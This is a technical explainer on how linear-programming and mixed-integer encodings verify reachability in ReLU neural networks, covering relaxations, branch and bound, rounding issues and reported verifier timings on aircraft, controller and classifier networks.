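# How linear-programming reachability verification of ReLU neural networks scales

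## Reachability questions, ReLU constraints and linear programs

Reachability verification of a neural network means proving whether any input in one set produces an output in another. Testing checks only the inputs chosen. This difference matters most where a network would control machinery. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worked on experimental networks for a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's earlier certification included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but as they pointed out, no number of simulations can rule out a wrong advisory between the simulated cases.

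A linear-programming solver can answer reachability questions exactly for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), a common kind of neuron. The size of the network it can handle depends on how many linear programs it must solve and how long each one takes.

### The network and the query

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a series of layers, without loops. Each hidden neuron multiplies the outputs of the preceding layer by weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. In a ReLU network that function is max(x, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each ReLU contributes one ReLU constraint, y = max(x, 0), where x is the neuron's sum and y is its output. All the other relations in the network are linear because training has already fixed the weights and biases. The output layer usually has no ReLUs.

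Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, define reachability for a network that computes a function f. A set of outputs O is reachable from a set of inputs I if f(x) is in O for some x in I. A reachability query is the question of whether this holds for a particular network, I and O. To use a linear solver, we must describe each set with a finite list of linear equations and inequalities. A set with several separate pieces takes one query per piece.

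One of Lomuscio and Maganti's queries concerns a network that balances a pole on a moving cart. The network has four inputs (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular velocity) and two outputs, which score a push to the right and a push to the left. The input set contains states in which the cart has almost run off the left end of its track. The output set is defined by a single inequality, which requires the score for pushing right to be less than the score for pushing left plus 10. Their solver found a state in the input set whose outputs satisfy this inequality, which revealed an error in the controller.

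Robustness to small input changes can also be written as a reachability question. Take an image x₀ to which a classifier gives the label i, and let each pixel move by at most ε, the perturbation radius. The input set is then a box with two inequalities per pixel. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, define the desired outputs as those in which label i scores higher than every other label. A verifier can therefore run one query for each rival label j, checking whether any image in the box gives j a score at least as high as that of i. For a classifier of handwritten digits, this makes nine queries per image. Any image that meets this condition is an adversarial example, a slightly altered input that the network misclassifies. Lomuscio and Maganti describe the search for adversarial examples as a special case of reachability in which the input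 set surrounds one specific input. A query about the cart may cover a much larger region.

### One neuron, two linear cases

A linear program, or LP, is the problem of making a linear function as large or as small as possible while its real-valued variables obey a list of linear constraints. A reachability query needs less than that, since any point that satisfies all the constraints (a feasible point) will do. The obstacle is the ReLU constraint, whose graph has a corner at zero and which no list of linear constraints can express exactly over a range that includes both sides of the corner. On either side of it, though, the constraint is linear:

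- active phase: x ≥ 0 and y = x
- inactive phase: x ≤ 0 and y = 0

Both cases give y = 0 at x = 0, so their overlap there is harmless. The difficulty of a ReLU comes entirely from the "or" between the two cases.

Once every neuron in the network has a chosen phase, each ReLU constraint becomes one equation and one inequality. The descriptions of I and O are already linear, so the result is an ordinary LP. Any LP can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, use this to locate the source of the difficulty. A list of phases is a short certificate for a yes-answer to a reachability query, because an LP solver can recover an input from it.

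Without such a list, a verifier has to search for one. If n neurons have free phases, there are 2ⁿ possible combinations, so the search may require solving up to 2ⁿ linear programs. Twenty neurons give about a million. The aircraft networks of Katz and colleagues have 300 ReLUs each, and 2³⁰⁰ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Conversely, Sälzer and Lange conclude that if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, 2ⁿ is only a constant factor, and the query takes polynomial time however many inputs and linear neurons the network has.

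### A network with two ReLUs

Katz and colleagues illustrate their algorithm on a network small enough to solve by hand. It has one input v, two hidden neurons and one output w:

h₁ = max(v, 0), h₂ = max(−v, 0), w = h₁ + h₂.

They describe the output as always identical to the input, but the equations give the absolute value of v, which equals v on the range they query. Their query is whether some v between 0 and 1 produces a w between 0.5 and 1. The last column of the table adds the harder question of whether any v between −1 and 1 produces an output of 1.5 or more.

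| h₁ | h₂ | Inputs with these phases | Output | Query: 0 ≤ v ≤ 1, 0.5 ≤ w ≤ 1 | Query: −1 ≤ v ≤ 1, w ≥ 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | v ≥ 0 | w = v | any v from 0.5 to 1 | no solution, since w ≤ 1 |
| inactive | active | v ≤ 0 | w = −v | no solution: only v = 0 is left, and w = 0 | no solution, since w ≤ 1 |
| active | active | v = 0 only | w = 0 | no solution | no solution |
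| inactive | inactive | v = 0 only | w = 0 | no solution | no solution |

Each row is one linear program. Only two of the four phase patterns occur over a range of inputs. The other two occur only at v = 0, where the rows for the first two already give the correct output, so a solver that could identify them in advance could skip half the linear programs. In larger networks, the number of patterns that occur can also be far smaller than 2ⁿ.

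The two queries also differ in how much work they take. The query in the fifth column has a solution, and a search that starts with the top row can stop there. The query in the last column has no solution, and proving this requires showing that all four programs are infeasible, either one at a time or with an argument that covers several at once.

### One linear program around one input

The simplest way to use these facts is to avoid the search. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, wanted to know how far an image lies from its nearest adversarial example. They ran the network on the image, recorded each neuron's phase, and added constraints that keep every neuron in that phase. The inputs that satisfy these constraints form a convex region around the image on which the network is one linear function. A single LP then finds the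 smallest t such that changing each pixel by at most t can produce an input in the region with a chosen different label.

Network size only mildly limits a method of this kind. On LeNet, a network that classifies handwritten digits, the computation took about 1.5 seconds per image. Bastani and colleagues reached this speed by first giving the solver only the equations, then adding inequalities as trial solutions violated them. With all the constraints included from the start, one image took more than two minutes. On a 23-layer network that classifies small colour photographs, one image took 10 to 15 seconds on an eight-core processor. When each pixel could change by at most 20 steps on the 0–255 scale, the method found adversarial examples for 7.15% of the digit images, compared with 1.32% for an earlier search based on numerical optimisation.

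The LP covers only its own region, so it can miss solutions elsewhere. In the two-ReLU network, suppose v ranges from −1 to 0.5, the output must be at least 0.7, and the search starts from v = 0.2. There h₁ is active and h₂ is inactive, which confines the LP to inputs between 0 and 0.5. The LP has no solution, although v = −0.7 meets the requirement. Bastani and colleagues also tried only the label with the second-highest score, so an input with a third label might be closer still. Both shortcuts can make the estimated distance too large but not too small, so a large estimate does not prove that the network is robust. Any adversarial example the LP returns is still real. Katz and colleagues also point out that if some neuron's sum at the starting image is exactly zero, inputs of either phase lie arbitrarily close by, and it is unclear which phase the LP should impose.

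### Complete and incomplete verifiers

To prove that every output stays within a safe set, a verifier usually checks whether any unsafe output is reachable. If the query has a solution, that solution is a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. If it has no solution, the property holds for every input in the input set. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes this correspondence for constraint-based methods generally. Three of Lomuscio and Maganti's four queries on the cart controller had no solution, which established the intended behaviour in those regions. The fourth had a solution, which exposed the error described above.

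Katz and colleagues used pairs of such answers to bracket a robustness radius. Around one input of an aircraft network, they found an adversarial example at radius 0.05 in 24 seconds. Proving that none exists at 0.025 took 609 seconds, about 25 times as long, even though the box was smaller. One input shows little about times in general, but a proof should be expected to take longer, because finding an adversarial example requires only one phase pattern that works, while proving that none exists requires ruling out every pattern.

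A complete verifier always reaches one of these two answers, given enough time. An incomplete one may also return "unknown". Many incomplete tools compute a region that certainly contains all possible outputs and perhaps some impossible ones. If that region misses the unsafe set, the property holds. If the two overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain only impossible outputs. On the two-ReLU network with v between −1 and 1, each hidden neuron has an output between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic places w between 0 and 2. This proves that w is never negative, but it leaves the question about w ≥ 1.5 open, because interval arithmetic does not account for the fact that h₁ and h₂ cannot both be large at once. The four linear programs do answer that question. Liu and colleagues class the method of Bastani and colleagues as incomplete for a different reason, which is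 that it considers only one linear piece of the network.

Urban and Miné note that the guarantees of complete methods typically apply to exact real numbers, while computers calculate with rounded ones. Katz and colleagues checked the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps of their solver and rebuilt its equations when the error exceeded one millionth, but they do not claim that this makes a "no" answer certain.

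### What a number of ReLUs can mean

Reports on these tools often give their reach as a number of ReLUs, which could mean all the ReLUs in the network or only those whose phase the input set leaves open. The number of linear programs depends on the second count. In the two-ReLU network, inputs v between 0 and 1 settle both phases (h₁ is active, and h₂ outputs zero throughout), so one LP answers the query. If v instead runs from −1 to 1, both phases are open, and the same network has two undecided neurons instead of none. In practice, a tool uses computed bounds on each neuron's sum and counts the neuron as undecided, or unstable, if those bounds allow both phases, even when no input in the set produces one of them.

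The usual way to give a solver the choice of phases is a mixed-integer linear program, which records each neuron's phase in a binary variable, restricted to 0 or 1. The number of these variables is a third possible count. Lomuscio and Maganti define their encoding with one binary variable per ReLU. Yet for a pendulum controller with three hidden layers of 32 neurons, or 96 ReLUs, they report 41 binary variables in three queries and 48 in a fourth. Presumably the input sets had already determined the remaining phases, which would also explain why the number varies while the network stays the same.

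Size alone is not enough to compare the difficulty of verifying Bastani and colleagues' 23-layer network with that of verifying Katz and colleagues' aircraft network, which has 300 ReLUs. Bastani and colleagues' linear program has no undecided neurons by construction. Katz and colleagues posed queries over regions in which neurons could take either phase, so their solver had to account for both.

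## Encoding a ReLU network as a mixed-integer linear program

A verifier can use binary variables to record the phases, write the network, the input set and the output set as one mixed-integer linear program (MILP), and let a general-purpose solver choose the phases. Lomuscio and Maganti used Gurobi, a commercial solver. The solving time depends heavily on how the verifier writes the ReLU constraints, because encodings with the same solutions can lead to very different searches.

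### Four inequalities per ReLU

Lomuscio and Maganti give each ReLU one binary variable δ, and they use a large constant M, known as the big-M constant. For a neuron with sum x and output y, the encoding consists of four inequalities:

1. y ≥ x
2. y ≤ x + Mδ
3. y ≥ 0
4. y ≤ M(1 − δ)

Inequalities 1 and 3 hold in either phase, since max(x, 0) is never smaller than x or 0. They stop y from falling below the correct value. The other two inequalities stop y from rising above that value, and δ determines which of the two has an effect.

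If δ = 0, inequality 2 becomes y ≤ x, which together with inequality 1 gives y = x. Inequality 3 then requires x ≥ 0, so the neuron is active. Inequality 4 becomes y ≤ M, which restricts nothing as long as M is large enough. If δ = 1, inequality 4 becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0. Inequality 1 then requires x ≤ 0, which makes the neuron inactive, and inequality 2 only requires x ≥ −M.

The constant M must be at least as large as the largest absolute value that x can take for inputs in the set. Lomuscio and Maganti require only that it be "sufficiently large". If M is too small, the program excludes values that the network can actually produce. In the two-ReLU network of the previous section, h₁ = max(v, 0), h₂ = max(−v, 0), w = h₁ + h₂ and v lies between −1 and 1. Setting M = 0.5 would rule out every v beyond ±0.5, so the solver would wrongly report that w cannot reach 0.8.

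Maganti's *Verification of feed-forward ReLU neural networks* proves the encoding correct by checking both values of δ for one layer and then chaining the layers. An output layer without ReLUs needs one equation per neuron and no binary variables. Once constraints for the input and output sets are added, the output set is reachable exactly when the program has a feasible solution. The objective function can be the constant 0.

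Both works call the result a linear program, and Lomuscio and Maganti say that, unlike Katz and colleagues, they "only use linear programming". But by their own definition, a program that contains the variables δ is a MILP. This matters for scale because, as Maganti points out, solving MILPs is NP-complete, unlike solving LPs, and no polynomial-time algorithm is known for NP-complete problems.

### The size of the program

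Consider a network with 5 inputs, two hidden layers of 50 ReLUs and 5 outputs, and suppose that the input set is a box.

| Part of the network | Continuous variables | Binary variables | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 5 | 0 | 10 inequalities |
| Hidden layers | 100 | 100 | 400 inequalities |
| Outputs | 5 | 0 | 5 equations |
| Total | 110 | 100 | 415 |

The output set adds a few more inequalities. Each hidden neuron's sum appears in inequalities 1 and 2, so the 2,750 weights that lead into the hidden layers each appear twice. A verifier could instead give each sum its own variable, which adds 100 variables and 100 equations but lets each of those weights appear only once.

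The aircraft networks of Katz and colleagues have six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. The same count gives 310 continuous variables, 300 binary variables and 1,215 constraints. The program therefore grows roughly in proportion to the network and is quick to write down, while the number of phase combinations grows exponentially.

Binary variables can also come from outside the ReLUs. The previous section described robustness as a set of separate queries, one for each rival label. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) puts all the rivals into one program by encoding the maximum of their scores. Each rival gets a binary variable, exactly one of which must equal 1, and that rival's score must equal the maximum. This adds at most nine binary variables for a digit classifier. The verifier can leave out any rival whose highest possible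 score is no greater than the lowest possible score of another rival.

In most of their methods, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, 2020) express the maximum using ReLUs and linear functions. For example, the maximum of p and q equals q + max(p − q, 0). They report that this worked better than handling the maximum directly, even though it adds ReLUs to the network.

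### Relaxing the binary variables

A MILP solver usually begins by letting every binary variable take any value between 0 and 1, which produces an ordinary linear program called the LP relaxation. Every solution of the MILP also solves the relaxation, so if the relaxation has no solution, neither does the MILP. In that case, solving a single LP rules out every combination of phases.

The relaxation also admits values that the network cannot produce, and M controls how many. Adding inequalities 2 and 4 cancels δ and leaves 2y ≤ x + M, or

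y ≤ (x + M)/2.

The solver can attain this limit by setting δ = (M − x)/(2M). At x = 0 the true output is 0, but the relaxed output can reach 0.5 when M = 1 and 50 when M = 100. In exact arithmetic, both values of M give a correct MILP as long as x stays between −1 and 1, but the larger one makes the relaxation much looser.

In the previous section, checking whether the two-ReLU network could reach w ≥ 1.5 with v between −1 and 1 took four linear programs. In the relaxation, h₁ is at most (v + M)/2 and h₂ is at most (−v + M)/2, so their sum, w, is at most M. One LP is therefore enough to answer the query when M = 1, the smallest valid choice, but with M = 100 the relaxation allows w to reach 100, so the LP can't rule out w ≥ 1.5.

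### Separate bounds and the triangle relaxation

One constant has to cover both the most negative and the most positive value of x. Tjeng and colleagues use a separate number for each. If the computed bounds are l ≤ x ≤ u, with l below zero and u above it, their encoding is:

- y ≥ x
- y ≤ x − l(1 − a)
- y ≥ 0
- y ≤ u·a

Here a is binary, and a = 1 means that the neuron is active, the opposite of the convention for δ. Setting l = −M, u = M and a = 1 − δ gives the inequalities of Lomuscio and Maganti.

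We can find the relaxed limit by eliminating a. The last inequality requires a to be at least y/u, and the second is loosest when a is as small as possible. Substituting a = y/u into the second inequality and rearranging gives

y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

This is the straight line between the endpoints of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, it encloses a triangle, which is the smallest convex region containing the graph between l and u. Ehlers (2017) introduced the corresponding approximation of a whole network, now usually called the triangle relaxation, in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*.

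Bunel and colleagues compare it with the looser relaxation in Katz and colleagues' solver, which replaces the sloping upper side with the flat limit y ≤ u. The table gives the limits for a neuron with l = −1 and u = 3.

| Constraint on y | Upper limit | Limit at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact ReLU | max(x, 0) | 0 |
| Triangle relaxation | 3(x + 1)/4 | 0.75 |
| Single constant, M = 3 | (x + 3)/2 | 1.5 |
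| Flat limit | 3 | 3 |
| Single constant, M = 100 | (x + 100)/2 | 50 |

Even the best single constant allows a range of outputs at x = 0 twice as wide as the triangle does. The difference matters more in a deep network because each relaxed output feeds into the next layer's sums. In a test by Tjeng and colleagues on a digit classifier, replacing separate bounds with a single constant per neuron raised the mean time per image from 3.5 seconds to more than an hour.

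Bounds can also remove binary variables. If u ≤ 0, the neuron is always inactive and the verifier can encode it as y = 0. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always active and the encoding can be y = x. Only unstable neurons, those with l < 0 < u, need a binary variable. The network in the first table could therefore need far fewer than 100 binary variables.

The triangle is the tightest relaxation that uses only the bounds on x. Tjeng and colleagues note that x is a weighted sum of other variables, and that a verifier can use the bounds on those variables to add constraints. These constraints exclude more impossible values but make each linear program larger.

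### Branch and bound

When the relaxation has a solution that the real network cannot produce, the solver has to split the problem into subproblems. In branch and bound, it then relaxes each subproblem and discards those that the relaxation rules out.

For a small example, treat h₁ and h₂ in the two-ReLU network as separate outputs. The query asks whether any v between −1 and 1 makes both of them at least 0.4. No input does, because only one of them can be positive at a time. Both neurons have bounds l = −1 and u = 1, so the triangle relaxation gives h₁ ≤ (1 + v)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − v)/2. The search then runs as follows:

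1. The solver solves the relaxation of the whole problem and finds a solution at v = 0, with h₁ = h₂ = 0.5. Running the network on v = 0 gives 0 for both outputs, so this is not a real solution, and the query is still open.
2. The solver picks h₁ and splits the problem into one subproblem in which h₁ is inactive and another in which it is active.
3. In the inactive case, h₁ = 0, which is below 0.4. The subproblem has no solution, so the solver discards it.
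4. In the active case, h₁ = v, so v must be at least 0.4. The triangle then limits h₂ to (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3. This subproblem has no solution either.

With no subproblems left, the answer is no. The search solved three linear programs and never had to split h₂.

With M = 100 for both neurons, the limit on h₂ in step 4 would be 49.8, so the solver would also have to split h₂, raising the total to five linear programs. The increase is larger for the earlier query about w ≥ 1.5, which takes one linear program with M = 1 but seven with M = 100: the original relaxation, two after the first split and one for each of the four phase patterns. In practice, solvers tighten such constants before they begin, and on a network this small they would probably find the better value themselves.

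If no relaxation lets branch and bound discard a subproblem early, it solves 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 linear programs for n unstable neurons, almost twice as many as the 2ⁿ needed to check each phase pattern separately. Its only advantage comes from discarding subproblems before fixing every phase.

Bunel and colleagues describe the general algorithm as a search for a minimum. They add layers to the end of the network so that it has a single output, which is positive exactly when the property holds. The algorithm keeps a list of open subproblems, each with a lower bound on the output computed from the relaxation, and records the smallest output found so far on an actual input. At each step it takes a subproblem from the list, splits it, computes bounds for the parts and discards any part whose lower bound exceeds that smallest output.

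Answering a yes-or-no query doesn't require the exact minimum. The algorithm can discard any subproblem with a positive lower bound, and it can stop as soon as it finds an input with a negative output. Bunel and colleagues search for such an input by running the network on random samples or on the input from the LP solution. Their implementation always continues with the subproblem that has the lowest bound, where a counterexample seems most likely.

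They also show that Katz and colleagues' solver and Ehlers's tool fit the same scheme, but differ in how they relax the ReLUs and choose which neuron to split. A verifier can divide the input set instead of fixing a neuron's phase, which narrows the bounds throughout the network.

### Where the time goes

The steps above give a simple account of the solving time:

total time ≈ encoding time + bounding time + N × t,

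where N is the number of subproblems and t is the average time to solve one of their linear programs.

Encoding usually takes little time, as the number of variables and constraints suggests. The time needed to bound each neuron's sum depends on the method. Interval arithmetic, which combines the smallest and largest values of the previous layer, needs only a few matrix operations. Solving two linear programs per neuron, one to minimise its sum and one to maximise it, can give tighter bounds. Tjeng and colleagues note that interval arithmetic is exact for the first layer when the inputs vary independently, so that layer needs no linear programs. An aircraft network with 300 ReLUs then requires up to 500 linear programs before the search begins, two for each of the 250 ReLUs in later layers.

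Computing bounds can take nearly all of the time. On a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, trained to be robust, Tjeng and colleagues spent an average of 3.44 seconds per image computing bounds and 0.08 seconds solving the resulting MILP. In harder queries, the search time, N × t, can exceed the bounding time. Bunel and colleagues studied a network with the same number of ReLUs at larger perturbation radii. Each linear program took more than 2 seconds, so the search could solve fewer than 1,800 of them within the one-hour limit.

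The terms affect one another. Spending longer on bounds can reduce N, because tighter triangles allow the solver to discard subproblems sooner. Adding constraints to the relaxation may also reduce N, but it raises t. Some of the methods that Bunel and colleagues tested recompute neuron bounds with an LP solver in every subproblem, so for those methods t must include every linear program solved for one subproblem.

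The number of ReLUs does not appear directly in this formula, but it affects the size of each linear program and limits the number of unstable neurons.

### Special ordered sets

It is also possible to write the ReLU constraint without M. A special ordered set of type 1 is a group of variables of which at most one may be nonzero. Many MILP solvers accept this condition directly and can branch on it. Maganti gives an encoding that uses two slack variables s₁ and s₂, which cannot be negative, and two binary variables z₁ and z₂:

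- y = x + s₁
- y = s₂
- z₁ + z₂ = 1
- at most one of s₁ and z₁ is nonzero
- at most one of s₂ and z₂ is nonzero

If z₁ = 1, then s₁ must be 0, so y = x and the neuron is active. If z₂ = 1, then s₂ must be 0, so y = 0 and s₁ = −x. Since s₁ cannot be negative, x must be at most 0.

Maganti tried this encoding because earlier research suggested that special ordered sets might handle piecewise-linear functions more efficiently. In what he calls "very rough experiments", the encoding was slower on most problems but faster on the network that classifies handwritten digits. He does not report the times and draws no firm conclusion.

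The relaxation may be one reason for the slower results. Without the two "at most one" conditions, the remaining constraints place no upper limit on y, so a solver would need bounds from somewhere else to discard subproblems early. This encoding therefore avoids choosing M but still needs good bounds. It also uses twice as many binary variables per ReLU.

### Rounding and exactness

The proof that the encoding is correct assumes exact arithmetic. Solvers use floating-point arithmetic, so a rounding error could make a solver reject a valid solution and report an unsafe output as unreachable.

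To prevent this, Lomuscio and Maganti add a non-negative variable ε to each neuron. They loosen the first two inequalities to y ≥ x − ε and y ≤ x + Mδ + ε. The solver then minimises the sum of the ε variables and accepts a solution only if that sum is at most a tolerance t. They set t to 10⁻⁶ for most problems. When the network's inputs are binary, they set it to 10⁻⁴ because of the techniques solvers use for binary variables.

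The loosened program tests whether the output set would be reachable if the neurons could make small errors that add up to no more than t. If the solver finds no solution, the output set is also unreachable in the exact network, barring solver errors. If it finds one, the set may still be unreachable in the exact network. For example, the largest possible output of the two-ReLU network with v between −1 and 1 is 1. If a query requires an output of at least 1.0000005, the loosened program has a solution with v = 1 and the first neuron's ε set to 0.0000005, although the exact network cannot produce that output.

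Running the network on the reported input will usually reveal a false solution, but this does not answer the query, because a real solution could exist elsewhere. A small t also does not guarantee a small output error. If a later weight is 1,000, an error of 10⁻⁶ in one neuron can change the output by 0.001.

Maganti describes the method as sound and complete "modulo the tolerance term chosen", and he recommends tuning the tolerance to the problem. This qualification matters most for queries near the boundary between reachable and unreachable. Bunel and colleagues tested such queries on a small network that predicts vehicle collisions, and Gurobi returned several incorrect counterexamples when they passed it the ReLU constraints directly. They saw no such errors on the aircraft networks.

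An unnecessarily large M can cause wrong answers as well as slow solving, because it magnifies rounding errors in δ. If a solver treats any δ within 10⁻⁵ of zero as zero, the term Mδ in inequality 2 allows y to exceed x by up to 0.001 when M is 100, and by up to 10 when M is one million.

Even if the solver made no rounding errors, its proof would cover only the network in exact arithmetic, and the deployed network rounds its results. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, developed a method that searches for inputs on which a complete verifier's robustness claims fail in practice. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) adds that floating-point results depend on the order of operations. Two programs that run the same network can therefore produce different outputs if they add the same numbers in different orders.

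## Network sizes reported by the early tools

Within about a decade, the largest network that anyone claimed to have verified grew from 6 neurons to more than 100,000 ReLUs. Most of the sizes reported in between are just those of the networks researchers chose to test. Their queries, machines and time limits also differed, so a tool that verified a larger network was not necessarily faster.

### Networks of 6 to 26 neurons

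The oldest figures come from networks without ReLUs. In papers from 2010 and 2012, Pulina and Tacchella studied sigmoid neurons, whose activation function is a smooth S-shaped curve. They replaced each curve with a piecewise-linear approximation and passed the result to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which looks for values that satisfy a logical combination of conditions, such as linear inequalities joined by "or". If the solver found a solution that the real network did not reproduce, they refined the approximation and tried again.

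Katz and colleagues say this method was limited to networks with 20 hidden neurons. Maganti gives a figure of 6 neurons, as does Ehlers in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, but both describe only the 2010 experiments, so their figure doesn't contradict the limit of 20.

Ehlers also cites Scheibler and colleagues (2015), who extended an SMT solver to verify neural networks and still found networks of 26 neurons challenging. The neurons were only part of the difficulty, because the queries modeled a pendulum and its controller over time, and the pendulum's motion was nonlinear.

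### 300 ReLUs in each aircraft network

Katz and colleagues described their aircraft networks as an order of magnitude larger than any verified before, which is consistent with the increase from 20 neurons to 300. Their solver, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard linear-programming algorithm that improves a trial solution step by step. Reluplex lets the trial solution temporarily violate some ReLU constraints and repairs them one at a time. It splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only after five attempts to repair the same ReLU. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough for the computed bounds to determine whether each of the others was active or inactive.

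The five inputs of each network are the distance to another aircraft, two angles and two speeds. The five outputs score the possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score. Each of the 45 networks covers a different combination of the previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties by searching for inputs that violate them.

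| Property | Networks | Result | Total time (s) | Mean time per network | Case splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores below a threshold | 41 | holds | 394,517 | 2.7 hours | 1,522,384 |
| | 4 | timed out | | | |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 1 | holds | 463 | 8 minutes | 88,388 |
| | 35 | violated | 82,419 | 39 minutes | 284,515 |
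| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | holds | 28,156 | 11 minutes | 52,080 |
| 4. Slower intruder ahead, moving away: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | holds | 12,475 | 5 minutes | 23,940 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | holds | 19,355 | 5.4 hours | 58,914 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | holds | 180,288 | 50 hours | 548,496 |
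| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | timed out | | | |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | violated | 40,102 | 11 hours | 116,697 |
| 9. Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | holds | 99,634 | 28 hours | 227,002 |
| 10. Far-away intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 | holds | 19,944 | 5.5 hours | 88,520 |

Reluplex finished 166 of the 171 combinations of property and network in about ten days of computing time, and timed out on the other five. Katz and colleagues don't state the machine or the time limit for these runs. The row for the single network on which property 2 holds may contain a misprint, because it gives about 5 milliseconds per case split, compared with 0.2 to 0.6 seconds in every other row.

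Every network in the table has 300 ReLUs, but the mean time ranges from 5 minutes to 50 hours. On the same network, Reluplex took 5.4 hours to check property 5, which covers distances from 250 to 400 feet, and about nine times as long to check property 6, which covers 12,000 to 62,000 feet and wider ranges for one angle and both speeds. Reluplex did not finish checking property 7, which concerns a different network and places almost no restriction on the inputs.

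The figure of 300 is therefore the size of the networks Katz and colleagues had, not a limit they measured. They came closer to a limit with global robustness, the property that no two nearby inputs, anywhere in the input space, produce clearly different outputs. A query for this property contains two copies of the network, so it would have 600 ReLUs for an aircraft network. They could prove global robustness only for small networks.

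### Gurobi on the aircraft networks

Katz and colleagues also compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers. They picked two aircraft networks arbitrarily and wrote eight simple queries, each to check whether one output can reach a given constant. All eight have solutions. Each solver had four hours per query. The table gives the times in seconds, and a dash means the solver found no answer in time.

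| Solver | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVC4 (SMT) | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Z3 (SMT) | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Yices (SMT) | 1 | 37 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| MathSat (SMT) | 2,040 | 9,780 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Gurobi (MILP) | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 93 | 4 | 7 | 9 |

Katz and colleagues attribute the SMT solvers' poor results to their slow exact arithmetic and their lack of direct support for ReLUs. Gurobi was faster than Reluplex on the three queries it solved. According to its logs, it finished quickly whenever it could avoid splitting into cases and timed out otherwise.

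This result depends on the encoding as well as on Gurobi. Katz and colleagues gave each ReLU two binary variables, b_on and b_off, which must add up to 1, and a constant M so large that it "can be regarded as ∞". A large M lets the relaxed output rise far above the correct value, as explained in the previous section.

Katz and colleagues' program also lets the output fall too low. It requires only y ≥ x − M·b_off, whereas Lomuscio and Maganti require y ≥ x in both phases. If M = 100, x = 1 and both binary variables equal 0.5, the relaxed output can be 0 in the first program but must be at least 1 in the second.

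A relaxation this loose rules out few subproblems and gives the solver little guidance toward a real solution. That could explain why Gurobi failed as soon as it had to split, although Gurobi can tighten some constants itself. The comparison also doesn't test how well the solvers prove that a query has no solution.

### Lomuscio and Maganti's eighteen queries

Lomuscio and Maganti judged Gurobi much more favourably. They ran 18 queries on six networks, using Gurobi 7.0 on a desktop computer with a 3.6 GHz Intel Core i7-4790 processor, and mention no time limit.

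Four of the networks are controllers for standard control problems. One balances a pole on a cart, and another balances a pendulum. "Mountain Car" drives a car up a hill that its engine is too weak to climb directly, and "Acrobot" swings up a pendulum with two links. The other two networks are classifiers, one for Reuters news articles and one for handwritten digits.

The table lists layer sizes from input to output. The answers come from Maganti, who describes the same experiments in more detail.

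| Query | Layer sizes | ReLUs | Continuous variables | Binary variables | Time (s) | Solution found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart 1 | 4, 16, 16, 16, 2 | 48 | 108 | 31 | ≤ 0.01 | no |
| Cart 2 | same | 48 | 140 | 39 | 0.02 | no |
| Cart 3 | same | 48 | 142 | 41 | 0.03 | no |
| Cart 4 | same | 48 | 143 | 42 | 0.04 | yes |
| Mountain Car 1 | 2, 50, 190, 3 | 240 | 406 | 117 | 0.06 | no |
| Mountain Car 2 | same | 240 | 404 | 115 | 0.04 | no |
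| Mountain Car 3 | same | 240 | 404 | 117 | 0.02 | yes |
| Mountain Car 4 | same | 240 | 407 | 118 | 0.04 | yes |
| Pendulum 1 | 3, 32, 32, 32, 1 | 96 | 154 | 41 | 0.05 | no |
| Pendulum 2 | same | 96 | 154 | 41 | 0.02 | yes |
| Pendulum 3 | same | 96 | 154 | 41 | 0.02 | no |
| Pendulum 4 | same | 96 | 161 | 48 | 0.65 | yes |
| Acrobot 1 | 6, 64, 168, 3 | 232 | 579 | 162 | 0.48 (three programs) | no, yes, yes |
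| Acrobot 2 | same | 232 | 569 | 152 | 0.66 (three programs) | no, no, no |
| Acrobot 3 | same | 232 | 590 | 173 | 3.31 | no |
| Acrobot 4 | same | 232 | 609 | 192 | 47.28 | no |
| Reuters | 1000, 512, 46 | 512 | 1,546 | 526 | 40.30 | yes |
| Digits (MNIST) | 4608, 128, 10 | 128 | 5,002 | 128 | 8.54 | yes |

Lomuscio and Maganti encoded only the last two layers of the digit classifier. The full network begins with convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, so the 4,608 inputs to the encoded layers are outputs of the convolutional part, not pixels.

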